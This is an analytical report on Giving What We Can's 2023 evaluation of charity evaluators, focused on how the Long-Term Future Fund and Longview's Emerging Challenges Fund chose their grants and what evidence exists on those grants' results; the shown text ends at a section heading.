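# Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation of evaluators and AI safety funds

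## What Giving What We Can set out to test, and how

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is an organisation that invites people to pledge 10% of their income to charity and recommends where to give it. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. GWWC relies on the advice of outside organisations, which it calls evaluators, rather than assessing individual charities itself. Evaluators recommend charities or make grants with the aim of having the greatest impact. In 2023 GWWC's research team began to review them. Two of the evaluators were funds that paid for work on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do serious harm worldwide, such as advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. GWWC recommended both funds after looking mainly at how they chose their grants. The main question this raises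 is whether such a review can replace measuring what the grants achieved.

The value of GWWC's own work depends on the answer to that question. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that each dollar GWWC spent on operations in 2023 and 2024 caused $6 of donations to highly effective charities. The estimate counts the money moved, and what that money achieves depends on the charities and funds that the evaluators pick.

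The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of several funds through which EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in the same movement, pooled donations and made grants. It started in 2017, when, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, few other funders made grants for AI safety. Its remit was broadly longtermist, meaning it aimed to improve humanity's long-run future, but in its later years it mostly funded work on AI risk. It specialised in small grants to individuals and early-stage projects, and it relied largely on part-time managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. EA Funds closed it in 2026.

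Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (ECF) opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and changed its name in November 2023. Longview mainly advises major donors, and the ECF was its fund for everyone else. It favoured "legible" work, meaning work for which a donor without specialist knowledge could follow the case for a grant. More than 2,000 people gave to the fund, and it granted more than $3.5 million before Longview decided, also in 2026, to close it. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 grants report* (2023) describes a round of grants including $220,000 for an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (an AI safety non-profit), $100,000 for work to discourage biological weapons programmes, and $52,000 for a Carnegie Endowment project on avoiding escalation to nuclear war.

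### Why GWWC stopped going by reputation

Before 2023, Giving What We Can (GWWC) kept a list of "trusted evaluators". It says it chose them on factors such as their public reputation among people who promote effective giving, and whether their stated approach seemed to fit its donors' goals. *Why did you decide to more deeply investigate the third-party evaluators* defends those choices on the grounds that the evaluators tended to share GWWC's belief that a good charity makes a real difference, does so at low cost, and has evidence or careful reasoning behind it. But a stated approach is an evaluator's description of itself, and no independent body had compared these descriptions with the evaluators' work.

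Other organisations had the same problem. Giving What We Can (GWWC) announced the project in November 2022 in *Evaluating the evaluators* (2022), which counted over 40 organisations and projects in public effective giving. More than 25 of them only raised money. These fundraisers had no researchers and in practice relied mainly on three evaluators: GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge. They seemed to choose which evaluator to follow based on reputation, personal impressions and sometimes habit. A mistake by one of the three would therefore affect many fundraisers. GWWC, whose research team then had two members, offered to do a quality check that all the fundraisers could use. It hoped that independent feedback would also encourage the evaluators to improve.

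One reader of the announcement asked who would then evaluate GWWC, and whether the layers of evaluation would ever end. The team answered that each layer has to add enough value to justify it. They thought a second layer was worthwhile because there were so many fundraisers and evaluators, but that a third was not while at most one organisation was evaluating evaluators. This is a fair defence of starting the project, but it leaves donors with only GWWC's published reasoning to rely on, and confidentiality later removed much of the detail from that reasoning.

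### The six evaluations of 2023

GWWC settled on two evaluators in each of three causes because it wanted to compare evaluators within a cause where it could, and it preferred a few thorough investigations to many less thorough ones. To choose them, the team surveyed 16 effective giving organisations, most of them national fundraisers, looked at where its donors already gave, and favoured evaluators from its old trusted list.

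The survey asked the organisations which evaluator they did not yet defer to but would consider deferring to after a positive review. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) reports that six of the 16 named Longview; only the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to raise human wellbeing, came up more often. GWWC chose the LTFF, by contrast, because its donors had given more to it than to any other fund for catastrophic risks, so a wrong recommendation there would have misdirected the most money.

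Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* sets out the verdicts, which the team first published on 22 November 2023.

| Evaluator | Cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Global health and wellbeing | GWWC continued to rely on its charity recommendations |
| Happier Lives Institute | Global health and wellbeing | None: GWWC stopped the evaluation unfinished |
| EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | Animal welfare | Recommended |
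| Animal Charity Evaluators | Animal welfare | Not relied on, either for its charity recommendations or for its grants programme |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Global catastrophic risks | Recommended |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Global catastrophic risks | Recommended |

GWWC dropped its evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute because it thought the likely benefit did not justify finishing it. GWWC's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reports that it later returned to the institute and decided not to rely on it yet. Of the five evaluators GWWC finished reviewing in 2023, one failed.

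The verdicts directly affected where money went. In the same month, GWWC launched its own fund for each cause as a default for donors who did not want to choose. Its catastrophic risks fund, the Risks and Resilience Fund, split its budget equally between the LTFF and the ECF.

The most obvious omission was Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which is open to the public. GWWC said in 2023 that it aimed to evaluate the fund the following year, but GWWC's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* shows that it did not. There were few other candidates. Townsend lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund as funders in the same field, but Manifund was the only one of these through which ordinary donors could give. On that platform, individuals fund projects or other grantmakers directly, without an expert evaluator in charge.

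### Criteria and procedure

The team wrote a list of starting questions before it investigated anyone, and Townsend's report reprints the list in an appendix. It opens with an evaluator's worldview and then turns to the quality of its work under five headings. A sample gives the flavour:

- Worldview: whose interests does the evaluator count, and how heavily? Does it prefer well-evidenced options or "hits-based" ones? (Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few large successes justify the whole.)
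- Focus on impact: does the evaluator's own bar imply that its picks are among the best available? Does it look back at how past recommendations turned out, and change course?
- Rigour: "Do they use all types of evidence available?" Does the evaluator consider how much more money a project can use well, and whether another funder would step in?
- Resources: does it have the staff time and expertise its method calls for? "How have organisations they've recommended performed over time?"
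- Incentives: "How independent is the research team within the organisation?" Does the evaluator gain or lose anything by dropping a charity?
- Transparency: how much of its reasoning does it share, and "How do they react to criticism?"

Most of this is a process review, which examines how a grantmaker finds, assesses and records grants. A few of the questions concern what the grants went on to achieve, which an outcome evaluation would examine, but the team did not expect to answer every question and left itself free to pursue those that seemed most important for a given evaluator.

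For the ECF, Townsend named three topics: the quality of Longview's grantmaking process, the cost-effectiveness of the ECF's past grants, and how the fund compared with the LTFF. Townsend argued, though, that past grants were not enough to judge the fund by. The ECF was young and, more importantly, had told donors that many of its grants would go to projects that somebody else would otherwise have funded. If another funder would have paid for a project anyway, the project's success is little evidence of what the donation achieved, because the donation's real effect depends on what the other funder did with the money it saved. So the team also examined Longview's grants outside the ECF and its coordination with other funders. This is a good reason to look beyond the ECF's own portfolio, but a weaker reason to look less at results, since the grants made with the freed money had results too.

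The researchers used the general list to make a first request for information. From the answers, they tried to identify the cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers would decide whether GWWC could rely on the evaluator. Some cruxes were broad. One for the Animal Welfare Fund was whether its system for reviewing and grading applications seemed to track marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar would do as opposed to the average dollar already spent. For the Happier Lives Institute, the cruxes were more specific research questions.

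In the third step, the team sent the cruxes and some further questions to the evaluator for comment, and sometimes changed the cruxes in response. It then investigated, sharing its thinking with the evaluator from time to time, until it felt able to justify a decision. GWWC worked this way to avoid surprises and to draw on the evaluators' knowledge. The drawback was that the organisations under review had some say in the questions.

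The team chose usefulness, transparency and justifiability over comprehensiveness and a uniform procedure. It therefore addressed different questions in each report. It did not build a common scoring model, so verdicts in different causes cannot be compared by score.

### The bar for a recommendation

The test changed during the project. At first the team asked whether an evaluator had "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities", given some sufficiently plausible worldview. External reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard if it was taken literally. In a footnote, Townsend attributes the problem to a confusing use of "most cost-effective" and explains that it was meant to require "no clear superior alternative that seems more cost-effective, ex-ante" (based on what one could expect beforehand) among the options GWWC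 had evaluated. The report's main text refers more simply to the evaluators best able to help donors maximise their impact.

An evaluator passes unless GWWC has examined another option in the same cause and has clear grounds to expect the next dollar to do more good there. This is much easier to meet than the first wording, because an evaluator does not fail because of an option that GWWC has not examined or only suspects is better. The test concerns expectations, so a fund may have passed correctly even if its grants later do less good than expected.

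GWWC had examined only two options in catastrophic risks, the LTFF and the ECF, so each fund could lose its recommendation only to the other. The team found no justifiable way to rank them, so it recommended both. If the researchers had known more about what each fund's grants achieved, they might have found one fund clearly better, and the other would then have lost its recommendation.

GWWC judged Animal Charity Evaluators' grants programme slightly weaker than the Animal Welfare Fund on several proxies for marginal cost-effectiveness and turned it down. GWWC added that it might have recommended the programme, after further thought, if the Animal Welfare Fund had not been available.

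Evaluators did have to meet a minimum standard. In Giving What We Can's *AMA* (2023), a public question session held a few days after the results came out, the team discussed a hypothetical cause with only one evaluator. That evaluator could pass without being especially impressive, as long as giving through it was better, under some sufficiently plausible worldview, than giving to the best evaluator in another cause. Asked who decides which worldviews are plausible, the team said it made this judgement subjectively, drawing on other organisations' research, and conceded that it had no strong justification for it.

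Passing therefore doesn't show how much impact a fund has in absolute terms. In the same session, the team said it was unsure how cost-effective the Animal Welfare Fund was but knew of no better option in a cause it considered important. It also recommended the LTFF and the ECF partly because it knew of no clearly better place to give. The test doesn't address doubts about whether grants can reduce the risk from AI at all. GWWC's more recent wording sounds stricter. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that GWWC asks in its evaluations whether an evaluator is among the most cost-effective places to give in its cause, and that the "answer can be no".

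### Limitations and conflicts of interest

GWWC acknowledged that it had little time. It spent about ten researcher-days on each evaluator, and much of that went to planning, internal discussion and correspondence. Animal Charity Evaluators, one of the organisations under review, said in a reply to GWWC's post announcing the results that the deadlines were demanding and had coincided with the end of its own annual charity selection.

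Townsend and a colleague, Sjir Hoeijmakers, also lacked deep knowledge of catastrophic risks, though they had some direct experience of grantmaking in the field, and the report required many subjective judgements. To compensate, they asked outsiders to comment, but only once they had a draft. Two of the three outside reviewers of the ECF report worked at Founders Pledge, whose rival fund GWWC had left out, a sign of how small the field was.

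The team saw nearly all of Longview's internal case for several ECF grants. For the rest, it saw what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of the considerations Longview had weighed. It also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. Townsend acknowledged that readers would have to take much of the judgement on trust, because Longview had removed sensitive information from some documents and GWWC could not publish details of individual grants.

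More research time would have eased all of these problems to some degree. Townsend also lists difficulties in the field itself, which extra time would have eased less. Experts in catastrophic risks often disagree on whether a given grant does good or harm, direct feedback on what works is hard to find, and there is no agreed measure of success.

GWWC had serious conflicts of interest in evaluating the ECF. It had initiated the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written its launch text and grant reports. Townsend, the main author of the evaluation, had also co-written *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022), which presented the fund as a strong option for a wide range of donors. Partway through the evaluation, GWWC handed the communications over to Longview. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says this was done to reach a more impartial decision.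 The handover ended GWWC's continuing role, but GWWC was still judging a fund it had conceived, run by a manager it had picked.

GWWC and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, when GWWC reached its verdict. Effective Ventures (2024) later reported that its projects were leaving to become independent and that its UK charity expected to wind down afterwards. GWWC generally thinks that some conflicts of interest are nearly unavoidable in so small a field, and that it is better to disclose them than to pretend they can be avoided.

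## What the review found at the two funds

GWWC found more to criticise at the LTFF than at the ECF, but it recommended both. It worried mainly that the LTFF was short of staff time, which had led to thin records and slow replies. It found Longview's grant files careful and could follow their reasoning, but it could not always check the facts behind it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

In its summary of the evaluation, Giving What We Can gave three reasons for recommending the LTFF. The fund attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them. It had significant room for more funding, which GWWC thought made donations more likely to be cost-effective. And GWWC knew of no clearly better place to give in this cause.

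A fund's room for more funding affects how much good the next donation does. A fund with more good applications than money can spend an extra dollar on a project it would otherwise reject, which should be nearly as good as the last one it accepted. A fund with too few good applications has to lower its standard or keep the money. The LTFF was short of money in 2023. Its managers, hoping for more donations, were holding back grants that met their old standard but not the stricter one they had since adopted.

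GWWC asked the LTFF to record more of its reasoning about grants, with more variety and better quality, and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty in keeping and adding grantmakers while applications rose, and noted that the fund knew this and was working on it. GWWC had limited access to relevant information, partly because the LTFF wasn't set up with an outside evaluation in mind.

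Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in February 2021, gave figures for the increase when she announced in 2023 that she was stepping down. The last two rows of the table are based on her figures.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
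| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Applications roughly quadrupled, while the number of grants rose almost eightfold. The higher success rate could mean that applicants had improved or that the fund had become less strict, and the totals are not enough to tell which. Bergal had no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had fallen. She mostly regretted how the fund had treated applicants.

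She had caused some of the growth herself by replacing three fixed rounds a year with a system in which anyone could apply at any time. She believed that this brought in good projects that other funders would have missed. It also meant that part-time managers, who generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week, had to handle about 17 applications a week, each with its own deadline. Several managers left during her time as chair, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the field lost a large source of money. As a result, the LTFF received more applications, and each decision became harder because less money was available.

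The process was sound in outline. A fund manager would question the applicant and check references before the chair reviewed the case. But according to Bergal, most applications were seen by only one manager and the chair. She had to check new managers' work more closely, so the turnover also slowed her down.

The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean was 54 days, but Bergal calculated it over the fund's whole history and warned that it was unstable, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. She said that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time, which raises the mean but barely changes the median. The fund's website had promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four, so typical applicants got roughly what they were promised. The fund failed the applicants who waited a very long time and those who needed a quick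 decision but didn't get one by their deadline. It wasn't slow by the standards of ordinary philanthropy. One experienced non-profit fundraiser guessed that two months was faster than about 80% of foundations.

The thin records matter more for judging GWWC's own verdict. A process review depends on what grantmakers write down, and a reviewer can't tell a good decision from a lucky guess if the manager recorded only two sentences about it. The thin records are therefore weak evidence that the LTFF chose badly, but they left GWWC with less to support its favourable view of the selection process.

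Under Bergal, the LTFF had also cut back its public explanations. It stopped requiring detailed public write-ups, moved to a database of grants, and allowed some grants to stay private. She saw this as trading some contribution to public knowledge for more good grants. A reader commenting on Giving What We Can's announcement of the results pointed out that the fund now published its reasoning for only a tiny minority of its grants.

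### How Longview chose its grants

Besides the grant files, Townsend had access to the questionnaires that Longview sent to grantees, its internal guide to the grant process, an annotated list of its advisers, and follow-up papers on several older grants.

Longview began with a long list of projects that already looked promising, for example because they worked on an important problem or because someone in its network had recommended them. The size of this network and the effort Longview put into creating opportunities both surprised the GWWC team. Longview had provided early money for some projects, helped shape the scope of others, and been closely involved in funding the creation of one new organisation.

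Staff then narrowed the list to the options they thought most cost-effective. GWWC could say little about this step, because judging it depends partly on seeing which grants were turned down, and GWWC saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not made it.

For the projects that remained, staff filled in a standard investigation template. Many of its questions were about the theory of change, or the steps by which the money is supposed to reduce a risk. GWWC could follow those steps clearly in the files it saw. Staff had often also considered how the grant might do harm, what the people involved had achieved before, and how far to trust the grantee's evaluation of its own impact.

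Outside experts contributed substantially to Longview's grant evaluations. GWWC saw the full list of advisers, which was much longer than the one on Longview's website, and found many files in which advisers had discussed the case for and against a particular grant. With their help, Longview could fund work that its own staff lacked the technical knowledge to assess alone.

Staff also considered what would happen if Longview did not pay, including whether another funder would step in. Even if one would, Longview might still pay, for instance because it could give the grantee more support, provided that the other funder would use its freed money well. Townsend found many signs that Longview coordinated with other funders in this way. In one case, Longview and another funder agreed to share the cost of a project and worked out the amounts together. But GWWC had not directly checked any detailed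 example of this coordination, which is a serious gap given how often the ECF expected to replace another funder's money.

When deciding on a grant, staff set out the main premises and the evidence for them. They also wrote down the case against the grant and, if they went ahead, why they found it weaker than the case in favour. They listed the outcomes they hoped for, often with forecasts. They then roughly ranked the available grants and funded the best, while considering whether to save the money or pass an opportunity to someone else. Townsend preferred this to deciding on each grant separately because it makes staff compare the options directly.

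### Two grants in detail

Townsend describes two grants without naming the recipients. One was an ECF grant in a technical field. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, and there were apparently good but confidential reasons for the ECF to fund it instead. Longview consulted two independent advisers, who were arguably among the best-qualified people GWWC could think of, and discussed the project with its previous funder, who also had technical expertise. Longview also collected references on the people it would fund, and all were very positive. It considered what would happen without the grant, planned a follow-up, and made funding conditional on how the work went in its first year.

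The GWWC team searched this file for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found nothing significant. It agreed that the grant was plausibly highly cost-effective. But neither researcher had direct experience of the field, so they had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. They could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, but a well-argued case based on a technical mistake would also have passed unless one of the advisers had caught the mistake.

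The other grant was several years old and came from outside the ECF. This time GWWC knew the grantee and felt better able to judge Longview's reasoning. Several funders wanted to support the organisation, so each could hold back in the hope that the others would pay. Longview had calculated a contribution meant to avoid this, though it blacked out the calculation before sharing the file. Longview's staff had discussed possible conflicts of interest and examined the grantee's own impact evaluation in some depth. They had also considered how its activities might do harm and why it might fail to repeat its past success. The one lapse GWWC noticed was that the notes on the individuals contained no negative points, which suggested some lack of balance.

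Longview had also forecast what the grantee would achieve on several key metrics in the following years and described what a poor result might look like. It later wrote two follow-up documents, but didn't fully check in either whether the forecasts had come true. GWWC checked them against public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level Longview expected.

This is the only comparison of a forecast with a result that Townsend describes, and it counts in Longview's favour. Staff committed in advance to figures that an outsider could check, and the figures held up. But this is limited evidence, because it concerns one grantee and modest targets are often exceeded. The forecasts also covered the organisation's own performance, which can improve without reducing any global risk. And because other funders were willing to pay, the grantee might have done just as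 well without Longview's money.

Longview's stated principles include hits-based giving, but it is hard to tell from a handful of ordinary grant files whether a grantmaker finds hits. Townsend said GWWC wanted to study the ECF's historically best grants more closely in a future evaluation.

### Uneven files and one-sided reports

Other Longview files were less thorough. In at least one, staff had hardly discussed how large the grant should be. The amount of written reasoning varied greatly between grants, although GWWC could not tell whether Longview had done less work on some or had shared less. The longer files were mostly for the larger grants, which is a sensible way to divide staff time.

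Forecasts were optional, and Longview told GWWC that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant. This makes it harder for Longview to learn from its forecasts. Disappointing grants are presumably less likely to be renewed, so the forecasts Longview never checks will tend to include its worst ones.

Longview also had no clear metric for the benefit of a grant and no fixed bar for funding, while several other evaluators, including the LTFF, used both. When GWWC raised this, Longview replied that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a bar up to date would take time away from finding and assessing projects. It would reconsider if the number of grants grew. Townsend accepted that this might be the right choice for Longview. In its public question session that month, GWWC similarly said that it welcomed metrics where they lead to better grants, but that they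 sometimes force more precision than the evidence can support. When grants are ranked informally, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the standard has slipped from one year to the next.

GWWC was largely responsible for the last fault, which was that the ECF's public reports left out possible downsides of its grants and the case against them. GWWC had written the reports with Longview's help. In almost every case where the team could see the internal reasoning behind a grant, staff had considered such points. Townsend acknowledged that the omission made the reports less useful to donors who wanted to understand the decisions, and judged the LTFF's public explanations more even-handed, though there were fewer of them. The omission was awkward for a fund that promoted itself as easy to understand, because donors could follow the argument for each grant without learning its possible drawbacks.

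### Comparing the funds

Townsend set out the differences so that donors with firm views could choose for themselves.

| | LTFF | ECF |
|---|---|---|
| Work on AI risk | More of its grants | Fewer of its grants |
| Typical recipients | Individuals and newer, smaller projects | Larger organisations, for specific projects, extra staff or other costs |
| Number and size of grants | Many small ones | Fewer, larger ones |
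| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Room for improvement in the process | More | Less |
| Likely effect of a donation | More often pays for work that would otherwise go unfunded | More often replaces money from another funder, such as Open Philanthropy |

Grant size explains much of the difference between the two funds' processes. An investigation that is worthwhile before a $220,000 grant, such as the ECF's to the Alignment Research Center, would be excessive before an average LTFF grant of $35,000. A member of the LTFF team made the same point about GiveWell, whose analysis was far more rigorous but whose average grant was over $5 million.

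Townsend therefore judged that Longview's process needed less improvement, but declined to conclude that its grants did more good per dollar. The reason given was that in catastrophic risks it is especially hard to compare different kinds of work and be confident about what the next dollar achieves. The ECF's preference for legible work is another reason for caution, since it may have ruled out some excellent projects, a limit that the LTFF did not face.

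The comparison also depends on whether a project would have found other funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LTFF project does one unit of good per dollar and would never have found another funder, while a carefully chosen ECF project does 1.5 units but would have found one half the time. In those cases, the donor is in effect paying for whatever the other funder supports next. The ECF is then the better choice only if that replacement does more than half a unit of good per dollar. Longview's files on its own projects, however thorough, are not enough to determine whether it does.

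When the ECF launched, Townsend leaned towards the LTFF, suggesting that some of the LTFF's small grants might be more cost-effective than a typical ECF grant. After studying both funds, Townsend no longer held that view, but did not favour the ECF either.

GWWC also credited the ECF because its legible projects, spread over several risks, suited the Risks and Resilience Fund. This fit was separate from the quality of the ECF's grants, and it was unsurprising because GWWC had conceived both funds. Townsend warned that the ECF was a poor match for donors who expected the best projects to be hard to explain, or who were confident that one risk mattered most. The ECF had said that it might stop spreading its grants across causes if one proved notably and persistently more cost-effective.

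GWWC planned to split the Risks and Resilience Fund's money equally between the two funds until its next evaluation. It did not base the split on an estimate that the two were equally good. An equal split had little downside because both funds had shown that they could grant millions of dollars a year and seemed able to grant much more, so GWWC did not expect its money to exhaust either fund's good options in the short term. GWWC left open the possibility of changing the split if the Risks and Resilience Fund came to supply a large part of the two funds' grant money.

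## What is known about the grants' results

There is much less evidence on what the two funds' grants achieved than on how the funds chose them, and nearly all of it concerns the LTFF. The LTFF evidence is mainly one outsider's review of early grants, a public argument over a video game that was never released, and the fund's own account of the careers it helped start. For Longview, the main evidence is GWWC's check of one set of forecasts about a grant made outside the ECF.

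### An outside review of early LTFF grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed grants from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Most of the grants came from the April round, in which the fund gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the managers had reopened applications for two weeks because of an unexpected donation of about $715,000.

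Sempere did the review quickly and mostly alone. He searched for each recipient on Google and on two forums where people in the field often post their work, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He followed up on some grants, but he could see only the fund's published descriptions and reasons, not the applications. He judged each grant by whether the recipient had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

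| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his own counts imply. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations, and these received about 40% of the money. He found very little about six others, so the success rate is between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. He was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up, he learned that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

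Sempere published only two of his assessments, because he thought that negative reviews could hurt private individuals and that his judgements were fairly speculative. One concerned Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which was hard to measure. The other grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the money kept the centre open until 2020, when it became financially independent, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Neither rating measures how much the grant reduced any risk.

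Recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied to do performed significantly better. This somewhat supports process review, because a grantmaker can check an applicant's experience before paying, and a reviewer can see whether the grantmaker did so. Other patterns were weaker. Individuals did better than organisations, but there were few organisations. Researchers who produced little seemed to have had vaguer plans, though Sempere warned that he might be judging their plans vague because they had failed.

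### What the success rate means

Readers disagreed about whether the result was good. Sempere found it disappointing at first, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for a fund that practised hits-based giving. One commenter's first reaction was that so many successes suggested the LTFF took too few risks. A fund that avoids unusual projects will have fewer failures, but it may also miss the rare projects that would have done most of the good.

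In reply, another commenter pointed out that a low success rate is good news only under particular assumptions. Grants might be either safe projects of modest value or gambles that usually produce nothing but occasionally produce something enormous. In that case, if the gambles are worth more on average, more failures can mean that the fund is choosing better. But if successes range from modest to very large, many failures are just a reason to think less of the fund.

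A third reader set aside the six grants with little information. Of the rest, six did better than expected, five did as well as expected and six did worse. The reader took this as a sign that the managers had predicted accurately, but was unsure whose expectations the ratings were based on. A fund that expects little can easily exceed its expectations, so such ratings are a better guide to the accuracy of predictions than to the value of the grants.

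The more serious problem for a hits-based fund is that the top category groups modest successes with huge ones. As one participant observed, the counts are consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the total benefit. There was also no similar figure for another funder, so the success rate couldn't help GWWC judge whether donors had a clearly better option.

The review was also out of date for GWWC's purposes. Commenters told Sempere that the LTFF had changed considerably between 2018 and 2021, and by 2023 it was handling far more applications. Sempere could also compare results with the published reasons for each grant, but an outsider reviewing the fund's later grants would mostly lack those reasons.

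### The video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the LTFF granted Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum could find no sign of the game. The company had released one earlier game, about building a city, which it had since abandoned.

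The critic doubted that even a finished game would have been worth the money, since Miles had already explained the problem clearly in videos. The critic estimated that $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. The critic also reported finding many other disappointing grants, including some to researchers who had published no papers, but did not list them, so it is hard to know how typical the video game was. Sempere's experience with unpublished work also suggests that a recipient with nothing online may still have done some work.

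The manager who assessed the application accepted that the grant looked bad in retrospect and would probably not make it again. The fund had approved it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. In the manager's experience, most early-stage ventures of this kind fail, and $100,000 pays for only two to five months of software engineering at market rates.

This is a reasonable defence of funding projects that may not succeed, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Another participant said that it's hard to predict whether digital content will find an audience, but there should be little doubt about whether it gets made. A member of the fund's team replied that the developer seemed to have worked the agreed hours. The fund had not made its payments conditional on intermediate results, and the team member thought that working out such conditions could easily double the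 time needed to assess an application.

Two of the fund's managers also disagreed about whether games of this kind do any good when they succeed. They discussed an existing game about an AI that makes paperclips, which more than 450,000 people had played in its first 11 days. One manager thought it an excellent game that conveyed the ideas faithfully, but knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The other, who had assessed the Lone Pine application, knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it had very likely been worth more than $100,000. They could have learned more from a survey of people working in the field, but because the game was already finished and popular, waiting longer would not have settled the question.

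The critic also argued that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. The LTFF's managers replied that donors should not expect this, because the fund's grants were much smaller (about $40,000 on average, compared with more than $5 million for GiveWell's) and because work on the long-term future lacks randomised trials.

The difference in grant size explains why the LTFF didn't study every grant in depth, but not why it didn't regularly study a sample. One participant suggested spending 2 to 8% of the fund's budget on evaluation, which would have been $200,000 to $800,000 based on the about $10 million it gave out in 2022. Another thought a very competent person could do a fairly good review for $60,000. A manager agreed the fund should publish more retrospective evaluation, and said it had commissioned some work but had been unhappy with the results.

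### Why the fund seldom forecast results or followed them up

The LTFF had not historically made forecasts, which would have made later evaluation easier by fixing in advance what counts as success. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, had tried to use forecasts in his work on LessWrong, the discussion site he runs, and estimated that a useful set took him at least five to ten hours. The slow part was defining the outcome precisely enough that people who often disagreed would accept the definition.

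Forecasting the results of every grant would have taken up much of the LTFF managers' time. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Habryka put the fund's workload at about 250 grants a year for the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At five to ten hours per grant, the forecasts would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours a year. One and a half people work roughly 3,000 hours a year, so forecasting would take up about two-fifths to four-fifths of their time.

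In the discussion that followed Habryka's estimate, one person suggested a less demanding approach, in which managers would predict whether they would still be very excited about a grant after one, two or ten years. A trusted outsider could give the later rating, in case managers judged their own past decisions too favorably. The fund also already had scores that it could have compared with results. According to Gleave, an AI researcher who was then a manager of the fund, the managers scored each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. He wanted to look back at grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely, to learn whether the fund should require agreement or back any project that excited at least one of them.

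Recipients had to report how they had spent their money, and managers informally reviewed grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. But managers evaluated a grant in detail only when its recipient applied for renewal. Habryka thought many recipients would reapply, so he expected these evaluations to cover a good share of the grants. He also expected to examine past work more carefully when a new decision depended on it. Gleave, however, expected the fund not to renew most grants, since many paid for career changes or one-off projects. As with Longview's forecasts, checking only at renewal would tend to miss the worst grants.

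Gleave thought it would not be cost-effective to evaluate every small grant in detail, but he wanted a more systematic review of some of them. The choice of grants would depend on the review's purpose. Managers who wanted to improve their decisions would learn most from grants they had disagreed about or hoped to repeat. Grants that donors had disputed, or where a manager might have had a conflict of interest, would be more useful for holding the fund to account.

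Neither approach would test the decisions to reject applications. Gleave knew of no rejected project that had turned out to be really good, but he had not checked systematically. He pointed out that the fund would hear of such a project only if someone else had funded it.

### The careers the fund helped to start

In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written about a year after GWWC's verdict, one of the fund's managers argued that the fund had played a sizable part in starting the careers of many people now doing useful work on catastrophic risks. The manager invited readers to think of junior people they respected in the field and search for their names together with "LTFF".

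Readers who try this may well find that the LTFF supported people who went on to do good work, but because the search starts from people who succeeded, it leaves out grantees who left the field or produced little. It also can't show whether the successful grantees would have entered the field without the grant. The same essay reports that in each cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, usually more than two-thirds of participants applied to the fund. With so many promising applicants, the fund would have supported some future successes even if it had chosen among them at random.

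The essay argues more persuasively that few other funders offered small grants to early-stage researchers outside the large AI companies. This is a reason to want such a fund, whether or not the LTFF chose its grants well. The author conceded that a full case would require cost-effectiveness analyses or direct comparisons with other places to give.

### Can process stand in for results?

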